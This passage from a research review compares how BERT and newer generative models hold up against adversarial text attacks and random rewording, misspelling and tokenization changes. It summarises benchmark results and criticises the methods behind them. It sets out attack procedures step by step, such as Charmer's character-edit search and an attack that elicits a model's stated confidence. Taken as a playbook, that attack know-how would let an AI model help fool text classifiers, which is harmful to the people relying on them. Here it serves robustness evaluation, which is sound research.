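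That study measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from the clean items to the altered ones. The drop is easy to interpret only if the models start with similar accuracy. A model that falls from 95% to 75% drops 20 points, and one that falls from 55% to 50% drops only 5, although the first is much more accurate on both the clean and the altered items. A model that gives the same answer to every item has a drop of zero, since the edits leave the correct labels unchanged.

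The survey describes PromptBench, whose attack benchmark is also called PromptRobust, as attacking the prompt at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning. For example, an attack might misspell the instruction to classify a review but leave the review unchanged. A fine-tuned BERT receives no instruction, so it has no comparable score.

### What a higher score leaves open

A new chatbot that scores 85% on AdvGLUE has avoided most of the errors that an attacker found in BERT and RoBERTa in 2021. An attacker who searched for errors in the chatbot itself might find just as many on other texts. AdvGLUE++ reduces this problem, but its items are also fixed, so they become outdated as developers release new models.

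ChatGPT's training data may also have included AdvGLUE items. AdvGLUE's public development set has been online since 2021, and developers train generative models on huge amounts of web text. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided GLUE in another part of their study because ChatGPT might have been trained on all of it. AdvGLUE's hidden test set offers limited protection, because Wang, Xu and colleagues made most of its items by altering GLUE's public development items. A model that has memorised an original sentence and its label may recognise a slightly misspelled version. BERT's fine-tuning used GLUE's training items but not the development items that AdvGLUE alters.

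The comparison is also between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. The chatbot might score lower because the instruction was unclear or its answer was in the wrong format, or higher because fine-tuning made the other model depend on quirks of its training examples.

Attacking the new model directly would solve the first problem and reduce the second, but chat systems often hide the confidence scores that TextFooler and similar attacks need. An attack may then fail because its search was poorly informed. In *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), the attacker instead asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer, replaces words one at a time, and keeps replacements that lower the stated confidence. This works on systems that return only text, so hiding the scores offers limited protection.

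### The same attacks on BERT and Llama 2

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ran the same attacks from scratch on a fine-tuned BERT and on Llama 2-Chat, an open chatbot from 2023 with 7 billion weights. They put each text in a prompt for Llama 2 and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels as the next token. This avoids unusable answers but requires access to the probabilities.

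They also introduced a new attack called Charmer, which edits single characters. It works in four steps:

1. It considers every character in the text and every gap between characters. A text of 100 characters has 201 such positions.
2. It puts a space at each position in turn (or deletes the space if there is one already) and measures how far this moves the model towards a wrong label.
3. It selects the 20 positions with the largest effect and tries every available character there, as well as deletion.
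4. It keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the label changes or it reaches a limit, which is ten edits for most tasks.

A faster version, Charmer-Fast, tries only the best position in each round. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it on Llama 2 and added a step that first picks out the most important tokens. The table gives attack success rates, with BERT first and Llama 2 second.

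| Attack | Edits | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 95.2% / 85.8% | 80.6% / 64.0% | 79.6% / 86.4% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that fit the context | 69.6% / 57.9% | 70.2% / 60.3% | 68.0% / 90.8% |
| BAE | Words that fit the context | 66.4% / 60.1% | 40.0% / 47.2% | 64.7% / 66.0% |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 81.4% / 50.8% | 71.6% / 49.9% | 65.7% / 51.0% |
| TextBugger | Typos and similar words | 68.5% / 41.9% | 75.8% / 58.9% | 74.1% / 79.6% |
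| Charmer-Fast | Any characters | 100.0% / 95.5% | 94.7% / 93.5% | 89.6% / 97.1% |

Llama 2 was harder to fool than BERT in 12 of the 18 comparisons, including all six on SST-2. On RTE, it was easier to fool in five of six. Neither model had a consistent advantage under synonym attacks.

The typo results depend heavily on how the attack searches for edits. DeepWordBug succeeded much less often against Llama 2 than against BERT on all three tasks, so a tester who ran only that attack would conclude that Llama 2 coped far better with typos. But Charmer-Fast fooled both models on nearly every item they had originally classified correctly. It needed slightly more edits against Llama 2, an average of 2.6 per SST-2 sentence compared with 1.7 for BERT, so Llama 2 may be a little more robust than these success rates suggest.

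Some of Charmer's examples may be invalid, because the attack can change any letter of any word, and changing one letter can turn "not" into "now". Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the original and altered texts with an automatic similarity score, which can miss a change like that. The synonym results have the same problems with meaning that human raters found in the BERT experiments.

The permitted edits also mattered more than the choice between BERT and Llama 2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser in front of BERT and attacked it with Charmer on SST-2. The attack succeeded on 70.3% of items under rules like those in the original experiment, which protect short words and the first and last letters, and limit edits to lower-case English letters. Dropping only that limit raised the rate to 99.2%, and dropping all the rules raised it to 100%.

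### Larger models fine-tuned for the same task

Fine-tuning a generative model for a fixed set of labels, as is done with BERT, lets the two be compared without the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), later extended to newer models, compares BERT with two fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Google's generative model, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. The tasks were to detect highly partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The study ran eight attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, on every model.

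Each attack's result on a text is a product:

score = (1 if the label changed, else 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in characters.

Both similarities run from 0 to 1, so an attack gets a high score only if it changes the label with small edits. For example, a successful attack with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while any failed attack scores 0.

When the attacks were designed to produce a particular label, BERT was the most robust of the three pretrained models on every task except partisan news. On fact checking, the best attack's average score was 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. But the larger Gemma was better at fact checking, with an F-score (a measure that balances missed and false detections) of 0.973, compared with 0.936 for BERT. The smaller Gemma was also more robust than the larger one on fact checking and rumours.

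This is direct evidence against the idea that larger and newer models are automatically harder to fool. However, a difference in training could have affected the result. BERT's fine-tuning adjusted all its weights, whereas the Gemma models' fine-tuning saved computing power by training only a small number of added weights and storing the rest at reduced precision.

A single model can also become more accurate but more vulnerable to some attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that a BERT model was 78.0% accurate on one dataset and 26.0% accurate after a TextFooler attack. Fine-tuning BERT on a different dataset beforehand raised its clean accuracy to 80.8%. TextFooler's success rate fell slightly, from 66.7% to 64.1%, but the success rate of another attack, A2T, rose from 25.4% to 33.0%.

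### A comparison that is too small

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about newer models. In their tests, TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of BERT's correct answers but never against Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa.

These results can't support a claim about large generative models, because the three models tested have only 110 to 250 million weights. They are also weak evidence about those three models, which apparently had not learned the task in the form Gidatkar and colleagues used. On 100 unaltered items, BERT was 48% accurate, no better than guessing between two labels, and Flan-T5 was 35% accurate. A properly fine-tuned BERT gets more than 90% of SST-2 items right.

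The number of attacked items was also very small. For RoBERTa, a detailed table lists seven failed attacks and 13 items that the attack skipped because the model was already wrong. These counts give a clean accuracy of 35%, but the paper's summary table reports 20%. Even if every attack on seven items fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%. As with GPT-J and BLOOM, a model that gives every item the same label would resist every attack. The study also did not run TextFooler on RoBERTa or BERT-Attack on Flan-T5, so its comparison of the three models cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the attack.

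### Does robustness grow with size?

Comparing BERT with one or two larger models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, instead used families of generative models that differ mainly in size. They turned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples. They then generated new attacks against each model.

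Their attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text. The main one, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses gradients to replace them one at a time with more damaging ones. The string usually looks like nonsense, so the results apply only indirectly to typos and synonyms.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but the effect depended on the task. On IMDB reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on IMDB and on judging whether a reply was harmless, but not on spam.

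More computing power helped the attacker much more reliably, with longer attacks succeeding more often at every model size. Larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training, but each example also took more computing power to process. When both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear for very large models with adversarial training.

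There is less evidence on how model size affects robustness to the kinds of edits in AdvGLUE. Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study that found larger models somewhat more robust to a word-substitution attack, which conflicts with the results for Gemma. *aiXamine* (2025), which tested a broader set of adversarial prompts, found that larger models generally did better on clean prompts but lost much of that lead on adversarial ones. It also found that fine-tuning other models on reasoning examples from a DeepSeek model seemed to make them less robust, although DeepSeek's own chat model was the most robust in the comparison. Training data may therefore matter as much as model size.

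## Reworded benchmark questions in generative models

The adversarial attacks described so far searched for wordings that would make a model fail. Chatbot users choose their words for other reasons, so it also matters how often an ordinary change of wording alters the answer. Researchers have tested this with random perturbations, rewording well-known benchmark questions without looking at the tested model's answers.

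### Lower scores and changed answers

Rewording can lower a model's score, and it can also make the model answer the same question differently. Let N be the number of questions, b the number that a model gets right only in the original wording, and c the number it gets right only in the new wording. Then

accuracy loss = (b − c) ÷ N

inconsistency = (b + c) ÷ N.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after rewording. If 90 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 8 points, but 10% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. If another model has 150 changes in each direction, its accuracy stays the same, although 30% of its answers have switched. The drop in accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the share of answers that change, which would be higher still if it included changes from one wrong answer to another.

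### How the questions were reworded

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, measured accuracy loss for 23 generative models, with between 270 million and 235 billion weights where the size is public. They used three benchmarks:

- MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to physics.
- SQuAD, used earlier to test BERT with typos, supplied 1,000 questions about passages.
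- AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases. A language model scores the answers against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

The prompts contained no solved examples, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens, was zero.

Kostić and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, an open generative model, to replace words in each item with synonyms. They prompted it to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms, and for SQuAD also to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. Llama returned the new text with a list of its substitutions. Unlike TextFooler, the method has no similarity threshold, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the results.

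For the syntactic changes, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, such as the subject and object. A program then listed the permitted transformations. For instance, a sentence can become passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject isn't "it" and the main verb isn't "have". Other rules move a question word or turn "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". If several rules applied, the program picked one at random. Llama then rewrote the sentence using the chosen rule.

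Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether each model's change in score could be due to chance. The test ignores questions whose result stayed the same and compares b with c, usually through

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

A value above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. The first model in the example above has a value of 80² ÷ 100 = 64, and the second has a value of 0 despite its 300 changed answers. A second test, Wilcoxon's, checked whether scores fell across the 23 models as a group. Neither test shows whether the new questions were as easy as the old ones.

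### One question before and after

An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. Llama made harmless changes from "idea" to "concept", "motives" to "motivations" and "imperative" to "crucial", but it also changed every answer option.

| Option | Original | After synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|
| A | Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
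| B | Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| C | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| D (correct) | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities |

A student who has learned that Maslow's theory is called the "hierarchy of needs" can answer the original question at once. The reworded version uses "ladder of necessities", which nobody calls the theory, so the student has to work out that a ladder suggests an order of importance. The student also can no longer rule out the other options by recognising them as names of different theories. The correct answer is the same, but the question is harder for people too. Llama made these changes even though the prompt included an instruction to keep technical terms.

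A substitution can also change the correct answer. For example, a physics question might ask which of velocity, mass, temperature and energy has a direction. "Speed" is an everyday synonym for "velocity", but in physics speed has no direction. If "speed" replaces "velocity", none of the options is correct, and any model that answered the original question correctly will be marked wrong or marked right only by accident.

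To detect the first of these problems, a tester must have people answer both versions of the question and compare the fall in their accuracy with the fall in the models'. To detect the second, the tester can ask an expert to answer the new question.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average drops for the 23 models. F1 is the overlap score used in the earlier SQuAD results. Kendall's τ, in the last two columns, compares the models' ranking before and after the change and equals 1 if the order stays the same.

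| Benchmark | Drop with synonyms | Drop with syntactic changes | τ with synonyms | τ with syntactic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, synonyms significantly lowered the accuracy of every model except the smallest, Gemma 3 270M. GPT-5-Nano lost the most, falling from 69.6% to 59.4%. GPT-OSS-120b, the most accurate model on the original questions, fell from 86.1% to 76.4%.

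Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. This is consistent with earlier evidence from *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), which compared the likelihood that models assigned to different versions of a sentence. BERT's scores correlated at 0.93 between active and passive versions, the highest of any model tested, but at only 0.27 between sentences with synonymous or closely related words, the lowest. The best models reached only 0.56 on these pairs, and human judgments were much more consistent.

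However, the gap on MMLU probably exaggerates how much more harm synonyms do than syntactic changes. In the Maslow example, the synonym version changes several words in the question and all four options, while the syntactic version reorders the question and leaves the options unchanged. On SQuAD, where the answer had to stay intact, synonyms did only slightly more harm than syntactic changes. This suggests that much of the MMLU drop comes from reworded answer options, some of which, like "ladder of necessities", replaced technical terms.

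Memorisation could also explain part of the drop, because MMLU has been public since 2020. If a model had seen the original questions in training, its lower score on the reworded ones would mean that its original score was too high, rather than that it misunderstands synonyms. Kostić and colleagues raise this possibility, but comparing scores before and after rewording can't separate it from the other explanations.

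### Does size help?

On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the questions. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in accuracy was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are not generally more robust and can be more fragile.

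A simpler explanation for the MMLU result is that small models start close to the roughly 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options, and rewording can hardly lower accuracy below that level. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. The last column of the next table divides each model's loss by its original margin over 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Share of margin lost |
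|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 points | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

By this measure, the larger Gemma models are about as robust as the smaller ones, and the two larger Qwen models are more robust than the smallest. The MMLU results are therefore no good evidence that size makes a model more fragile. *RoParQ* (2025) rewords questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks and measures how consistently models answer them. It found that larger models are usually more robust, though still somewhat inconsistent.

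### Do the rankings change?

Kendall's τ takes every pair of models and counts how many keep their order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

The 23 models form 253 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.98 means about three pairs swapped order, 0.93 means about nine, and 0.87 means about 16. Syntactic changes therefore reversed more pairs on SQuAD than synonyms did, although they lowered the scores less.

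Kostić and colleagues treat two rankings as strictly equivalent if τ is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8. To allow for sampling error, they require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for τ to be above the threshold. MMLU passed the strict test with both synonyms and syntactic changes. SQuAD and AMEGA passed only the moderate test with synonyms and neither test with syntactic changes, where the lower end of the interval was 0.75 for both.

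They describe leaderboards for complex tasks as brittle, but many of the reversals seem to involve models that were nearly tied. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when synonyms were used. Its score on a measure that gives partial credit for answers with a similar meaning fell from 94.1 to 92.0, and the four models that overtook it scored between 92.1 and 92.5. A different sample of 1,000 questions might have reordered these models just as much. The result is a good reason not to choose a model for a lead of half a point, but it doesn't suggest that rewording would make a weak model overtake a strong one.

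Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded only the questions and left the answer options unchanged. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Scores still fell significantly for the 34 models they tested, so reworded options can't fully explain such losses. The rankings stayed fairly stable, partly because the models' average accuracy on the original questions varied so much, from 24% to 87%. Six models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to 25%, probably because they picked the same option nearly every time, as GPT-J and BLOOM seem to have done on AdvGLUE.

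### Stable scores can hide changed answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy loss and inconsistency. They gave 13 generative models several paraphrases of questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, under settings that removed random variation between runs.

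Their paraphrases went through stricter checks than Kostić and colleagues' synonyms. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and a filter removed any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. A separate entailment model also had to confirm that the original and the paraphrase each followed from the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged the questions equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

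Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but many individual results changed. In the table, "majority accuracy" uses the result a model gave most often across the versions of a question. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where this result differs from the one for the original wording. The last column gives the share of questions with at least two different results.

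| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Majority accuracy | Mismatch rate | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, SimpleQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 8.2% |

Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same before and after rewording, yet its result changed on 23% of the questions. Some of these changes were to or from "not attempted", which the factual benchmarks record separately from correct and incorrect. Qwen3 0.6B got no SimpleQA questions right with either wording, so the 9.1% of its results that changed must all have switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Such changes matter to a user, but they are a different fault from losing a correct answer.

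The figures for mixed results also depend on how many paraphrases are faulty. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning, a question with five paraphrases has a 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, chance of including at least one of them. A few faulty paraphrases could therefore produce a rate like GPT-4.1's 15% on GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checks. Faulty paraphrases also affect the mismatch rate less, because one of them rarely changes the majority.

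Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in every version and those it answered correctly in at least one. In some cases, the second figure was about 30 points higher than ordinary accuracy. They treat it as an estimate of the knowledge that is stored in the model but not reliably retrieved. However, it must include some lucky guesses, and it can only rise as paraphrases are added, just as an attacker's success rate rises with more tries.

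Having the model paraphrase each question before answering helped a little, raising the share of correct answers for six of seven models on a sample of SimpleQA questions. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its share of wrong answers hardly changed.

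Increasing model size helped more clearly. Across six Qwen3 models, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering also improved accuracy and consistency on average.

### BERT and generative models on the same small changes

None of these tests included a fine-tuned BERT. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested BERT and two other small fine-tuned models, GPT-2 and T5, alongside five large generative models. Four of their six tasks were suitable for both groups:

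- sentiment, with film-review sentences from SST-2
- coreference, deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to
- named entities, finding and classifying names in a text
- dialogue, deciding whether the last message contradicts earlier ones

Only the large models did the other two tasks, GSM8K and IFEval. GSM8K is a set of maths problems, while IFEval contains instructions such as "use 2 bullet points", where a program can check whether the model complied.

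GPT-4o altered each task's texts in up to 17 small ways, including misspellings, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. For the four shared tasks, paid annotators rejected changes that were wrong or not fluent, then labelled the altered texts without seeing the original labels. If a change reversed the correct answer, as negation often does, the model being tested had to change its answer too. The researchers checked the maths problems and instructions themselves. Each kind of change had about 100 items per task.

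FLUKE's main measure is the inconsistency formula given earlier, except for named entities, where it is the change in an F1 score. In each cell below, the first number is the average over all kinds of change to the text, and the second is for the word-replacement test alone.

| Task | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.5 / 6.0 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 8.0 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 1.0 | 4.4 / 5.0 |
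| Coreference | 12.7 / 8.0 | 12.7 / 11.0 | 9.7 / 18.0 | 10.7 / 9.0 | 7.7 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.0 |
| Named entities | 7.4 / 5.0 | 7.5 / 6.5 | 6.7 / 4.8 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 9.3 / 8.5 | 13.0 / 9.4 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 / 7.0 | 8.3 / 8.0 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 5.1 / 2.0 | 8.4 / 10.0 | 8.2 / 6.0 |
| GSM8K | – | 2.9 / 1.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 5.0 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| IFEval | – | 10.8 / 9.1 | 8.3 / 7.1 | 12.2 / 11.1 | 8.8 / 7.1 | 12.3 / 7.1 |

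Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that large generative models are more robust than the small fine-tuned ones but still brittle. The advantage is small. BERT's inconsistency, averaged over the four shared tasks and all types of change, was 8.9%. Among the large models, it ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.1 to 9.0% for DeepSeek R1.

When words were replaced, BERT averaged 6.5% and was steadier than every large model except Llama 3.1. Most of the differences are within sampling error. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval on coreference is 12% to 27% for Claude's 18% and 4% to 15% for BERT's 8%. Synonyms are also only part of the test, which includes broader and narrower terms, idioms and invented words, as in "The bowl had a vibble".

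BERT appears far more robust in FLUKE than it did under attack. One misspelling per sentence changed 4% of its results on SST-2, while Pruthi and colleagues' one-edit attack succeeded 49% of the time. The training and the permitted edits differed, but most of the gap is probably due to the attack's search for edits that cause errors. FLUKE gives no reason to think that generative models handle ordinary synonyms better than BERT, and it doesn't test either on synonyms chosen to cause errors.

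Averaged over the models, word replacement caused more inconsistency than misspelling on all six tasks. On sentiment, for instance, the averages were 4.1% for word replacement and 2.1% for misspelling. Negation was much harder than either on most tasks. Even on GSM8K, where few other changes had much effect, negation caused inconsistency of 7% to 18%, often because a model gave the old answer to a problem whose premise had been reversed.

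### Larger models and reasoning models in FLUKE

To study size, Otmakhova and colleagues ran three versions of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K.

| Change | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Word replacement | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

They conclude that scale helps mainly with surface changes such as misspellings, but going from 8 to 70 billion weights reduced inconsistency at least as much for word replacement as for misspellings, and a good deal for casual style. Only negation stayed nearly as hard. Increasing to 405 billion brought no clear gain, though with 100 items per test, a change from 1% to 5% could easily be chance.

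The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which generate intermediate steps before answering, did well on maths and sentiment. On named entities, they were less consistent than the other three large models, and R1 was less consistent than BERT. Telling GPT-5 what kind of change the text contained did not consistently improve its performance.

Randomness may account for much of this weakness. Otmakhova and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their default temperature of 1 and the other large models at 0, so a reasoning model might give two different answers to the same text. R1's inconsistency on named entities was at least 8% for every kind of change, even those that barely affected other models, as one would expect if part of it came from variation between runs. Running the unaltered texts twice would measure this variation. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, which removed the variation,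 reasoning made the Qwen3 models more consistent on average.

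## Scrambled words and broken tokens in generative models

The misspellings in FLUKE changed few answers, but they were mild. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) damaged text far more heavily to test how much generative models could still understand. Some models still solved most of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K after the researchers scrambled every word of three or more letters.

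### Three kinds of damage

All the edits were random. A program picked 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words that had at least three letters and contained only English letters. It did not change numbers written as digits or the instruction before each problem.

In the typo condition, the program makes four edits in every selected word. It deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with a lookalike or one from a nearby key, swaps two neighbouring characters and inserts a random letter. "World" can become "wold", then "w0ld", "w0dl" and "w0adl". In the 30% condition, a problem with 40 eligible words gets 48 edits across 12 words. People seldom make four errors in one word, so this test is much harsher than ordinary typos.

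In the shuffling condition, the program puts all the letters of a selected word in random order, including the first and last. For example, "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" becomes "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi".

The last condition adds one, two or three variation selectors after every visible character. These invisible characters normally control how the preceding symbol is displayed. A reader sees nothing unusual, but the tokenizer splits each word into single letters with extra tokens in between.

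### How many problems the models still solved

With its reasoning mode off, the open model Qwen3-30B still writes out some working before its answer. It solved 94.1% of the clean problems, 48.2% with typos in 30% of the eligible words, 71.6% with 30% of the eligible words shuffled, and 40.7% with all of them shuffled.

| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | 30% shuffled | All shuffled |
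|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 26.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 33.1% | 1.5% | 57.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% | 75.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 62.0% | 5.5% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 81.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
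| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 68.4% | 6.6% | 91.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Typos did more harm than shuffling in every model. DeepSeek in reasoning mode lost only 4 points when all the eligible words had their letters shuffled, but about 20 points when 30% of them had typos. Unlike typos that delete or replace letters, shuffling keeps all of a word's letters.

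The number of edits per word also matters. When Zhuo and colleagues applied only one of the four typo edits, accuracy fell by no more than 40%, even when every eligible word was edited. Deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. Insertions were the most harmful edit in Pruthi and colleagues' attack on BERT, but that attack could search many possible insertions for a harmful one, while a random test uses only one.

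Larger models generally started with higher accuracy and kept a larger share of it when the text was corrupted. With 30% typos, Qwen3-0.6B kept 29% of its clean accuracy and Qwen3-32B kept 65%. With every word shuffled, they kept 1% and 65%. Zhuo and colleagues say that larger Qwen3 models are consistently more robust, but in their typo tests Qwen3-30B did worse than the 14B model, and Qwen3-235B did worse than the 32B one. The 30B and 235B models use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their weights for each token, which may be part of the reason.

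When 30% of the words had typos, reasoning mode helped all three models that had one. With every word shuffled, it helped DeepSeek but lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0%. Qwen3-235B had scored 88.2% in reasoning mode with 70% of the words shuffled. Its accuracy may have dropped so suddenly because its reasoning grew too long and hit an output limit, though the paper doesn't examine this.

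Zhuo and colleagues also describe the Llama models as less robust than Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but the ranking depends on how the text is damaged. Llama 3.1 70B clearly did worse with invisible characters. When one was inserted after each visible character, it was 10.0% accurate and Qwen3-30B was 43.4% accurate. But with reasoning mode off, Llama 3.1 beat both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B at every level of typos. It also beat Qwen3-30B on shuffled words, except when every word was shuffled.

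These scores may overstate how well the models read damaged text. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that had seen a problem in training might recognise it from its intact numbers and a few legible words. Zhuo and colleagues describe the shuffled text as almost unreadable to humans but report no test with human readers.

### Odd tokens or missing letters?

A misspelling changes both a word's letters and the tokens the model receives. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues left the text unchanged and varied only how it was split into tokens. In one version, every character became its own token. In another, they split each word at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e".

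| Model | Normal tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | – | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | – | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | – | 24.0% |

Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points when it received text as single characters, compared with 46 points from typos in 30% of the words. For this model, unusual tokenization alone explains little of the loss from typos. The smallest model, by contrast, lost 35 points with single characters, slightly more than from shuffling 30% of the words, so broken tokens could account for much of its trouble with damaged text.

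Tokenization can also matter more than the amount of noise when text contains extra characters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character instead of an invisible one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. The model did better with two "A"s, although that text contains more noise. With only one, the tokenizer often merged the "A" and a neighbouring letter into a single token, which hid the real letter. When they forced the tokenizer to keep the characters separate, the anomaly disappeared.

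Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a larger effect on programming tasks. They split the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks, into tokens in many different ways without changing any characters. OLMo-2 7B, an open model, struggled with these recut prompts, failing more often than on normally tokenized prompts with random typos. But the typos were much milder than Zhuo and colleagues', with at most one changed or doubled letter per selected token. They also affected only the description of each task, while the recutting seems to have extended to the surrounding code.

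Among the models that Jain and colleagues compared on HumanEval, recutting hurt Qwen3-8B least and Gemma and Pythia models much more. It also helped on a few tasks, where OLMo-2 found correct programs that it had not found from the normal prompt.

### Writing out a clean version first

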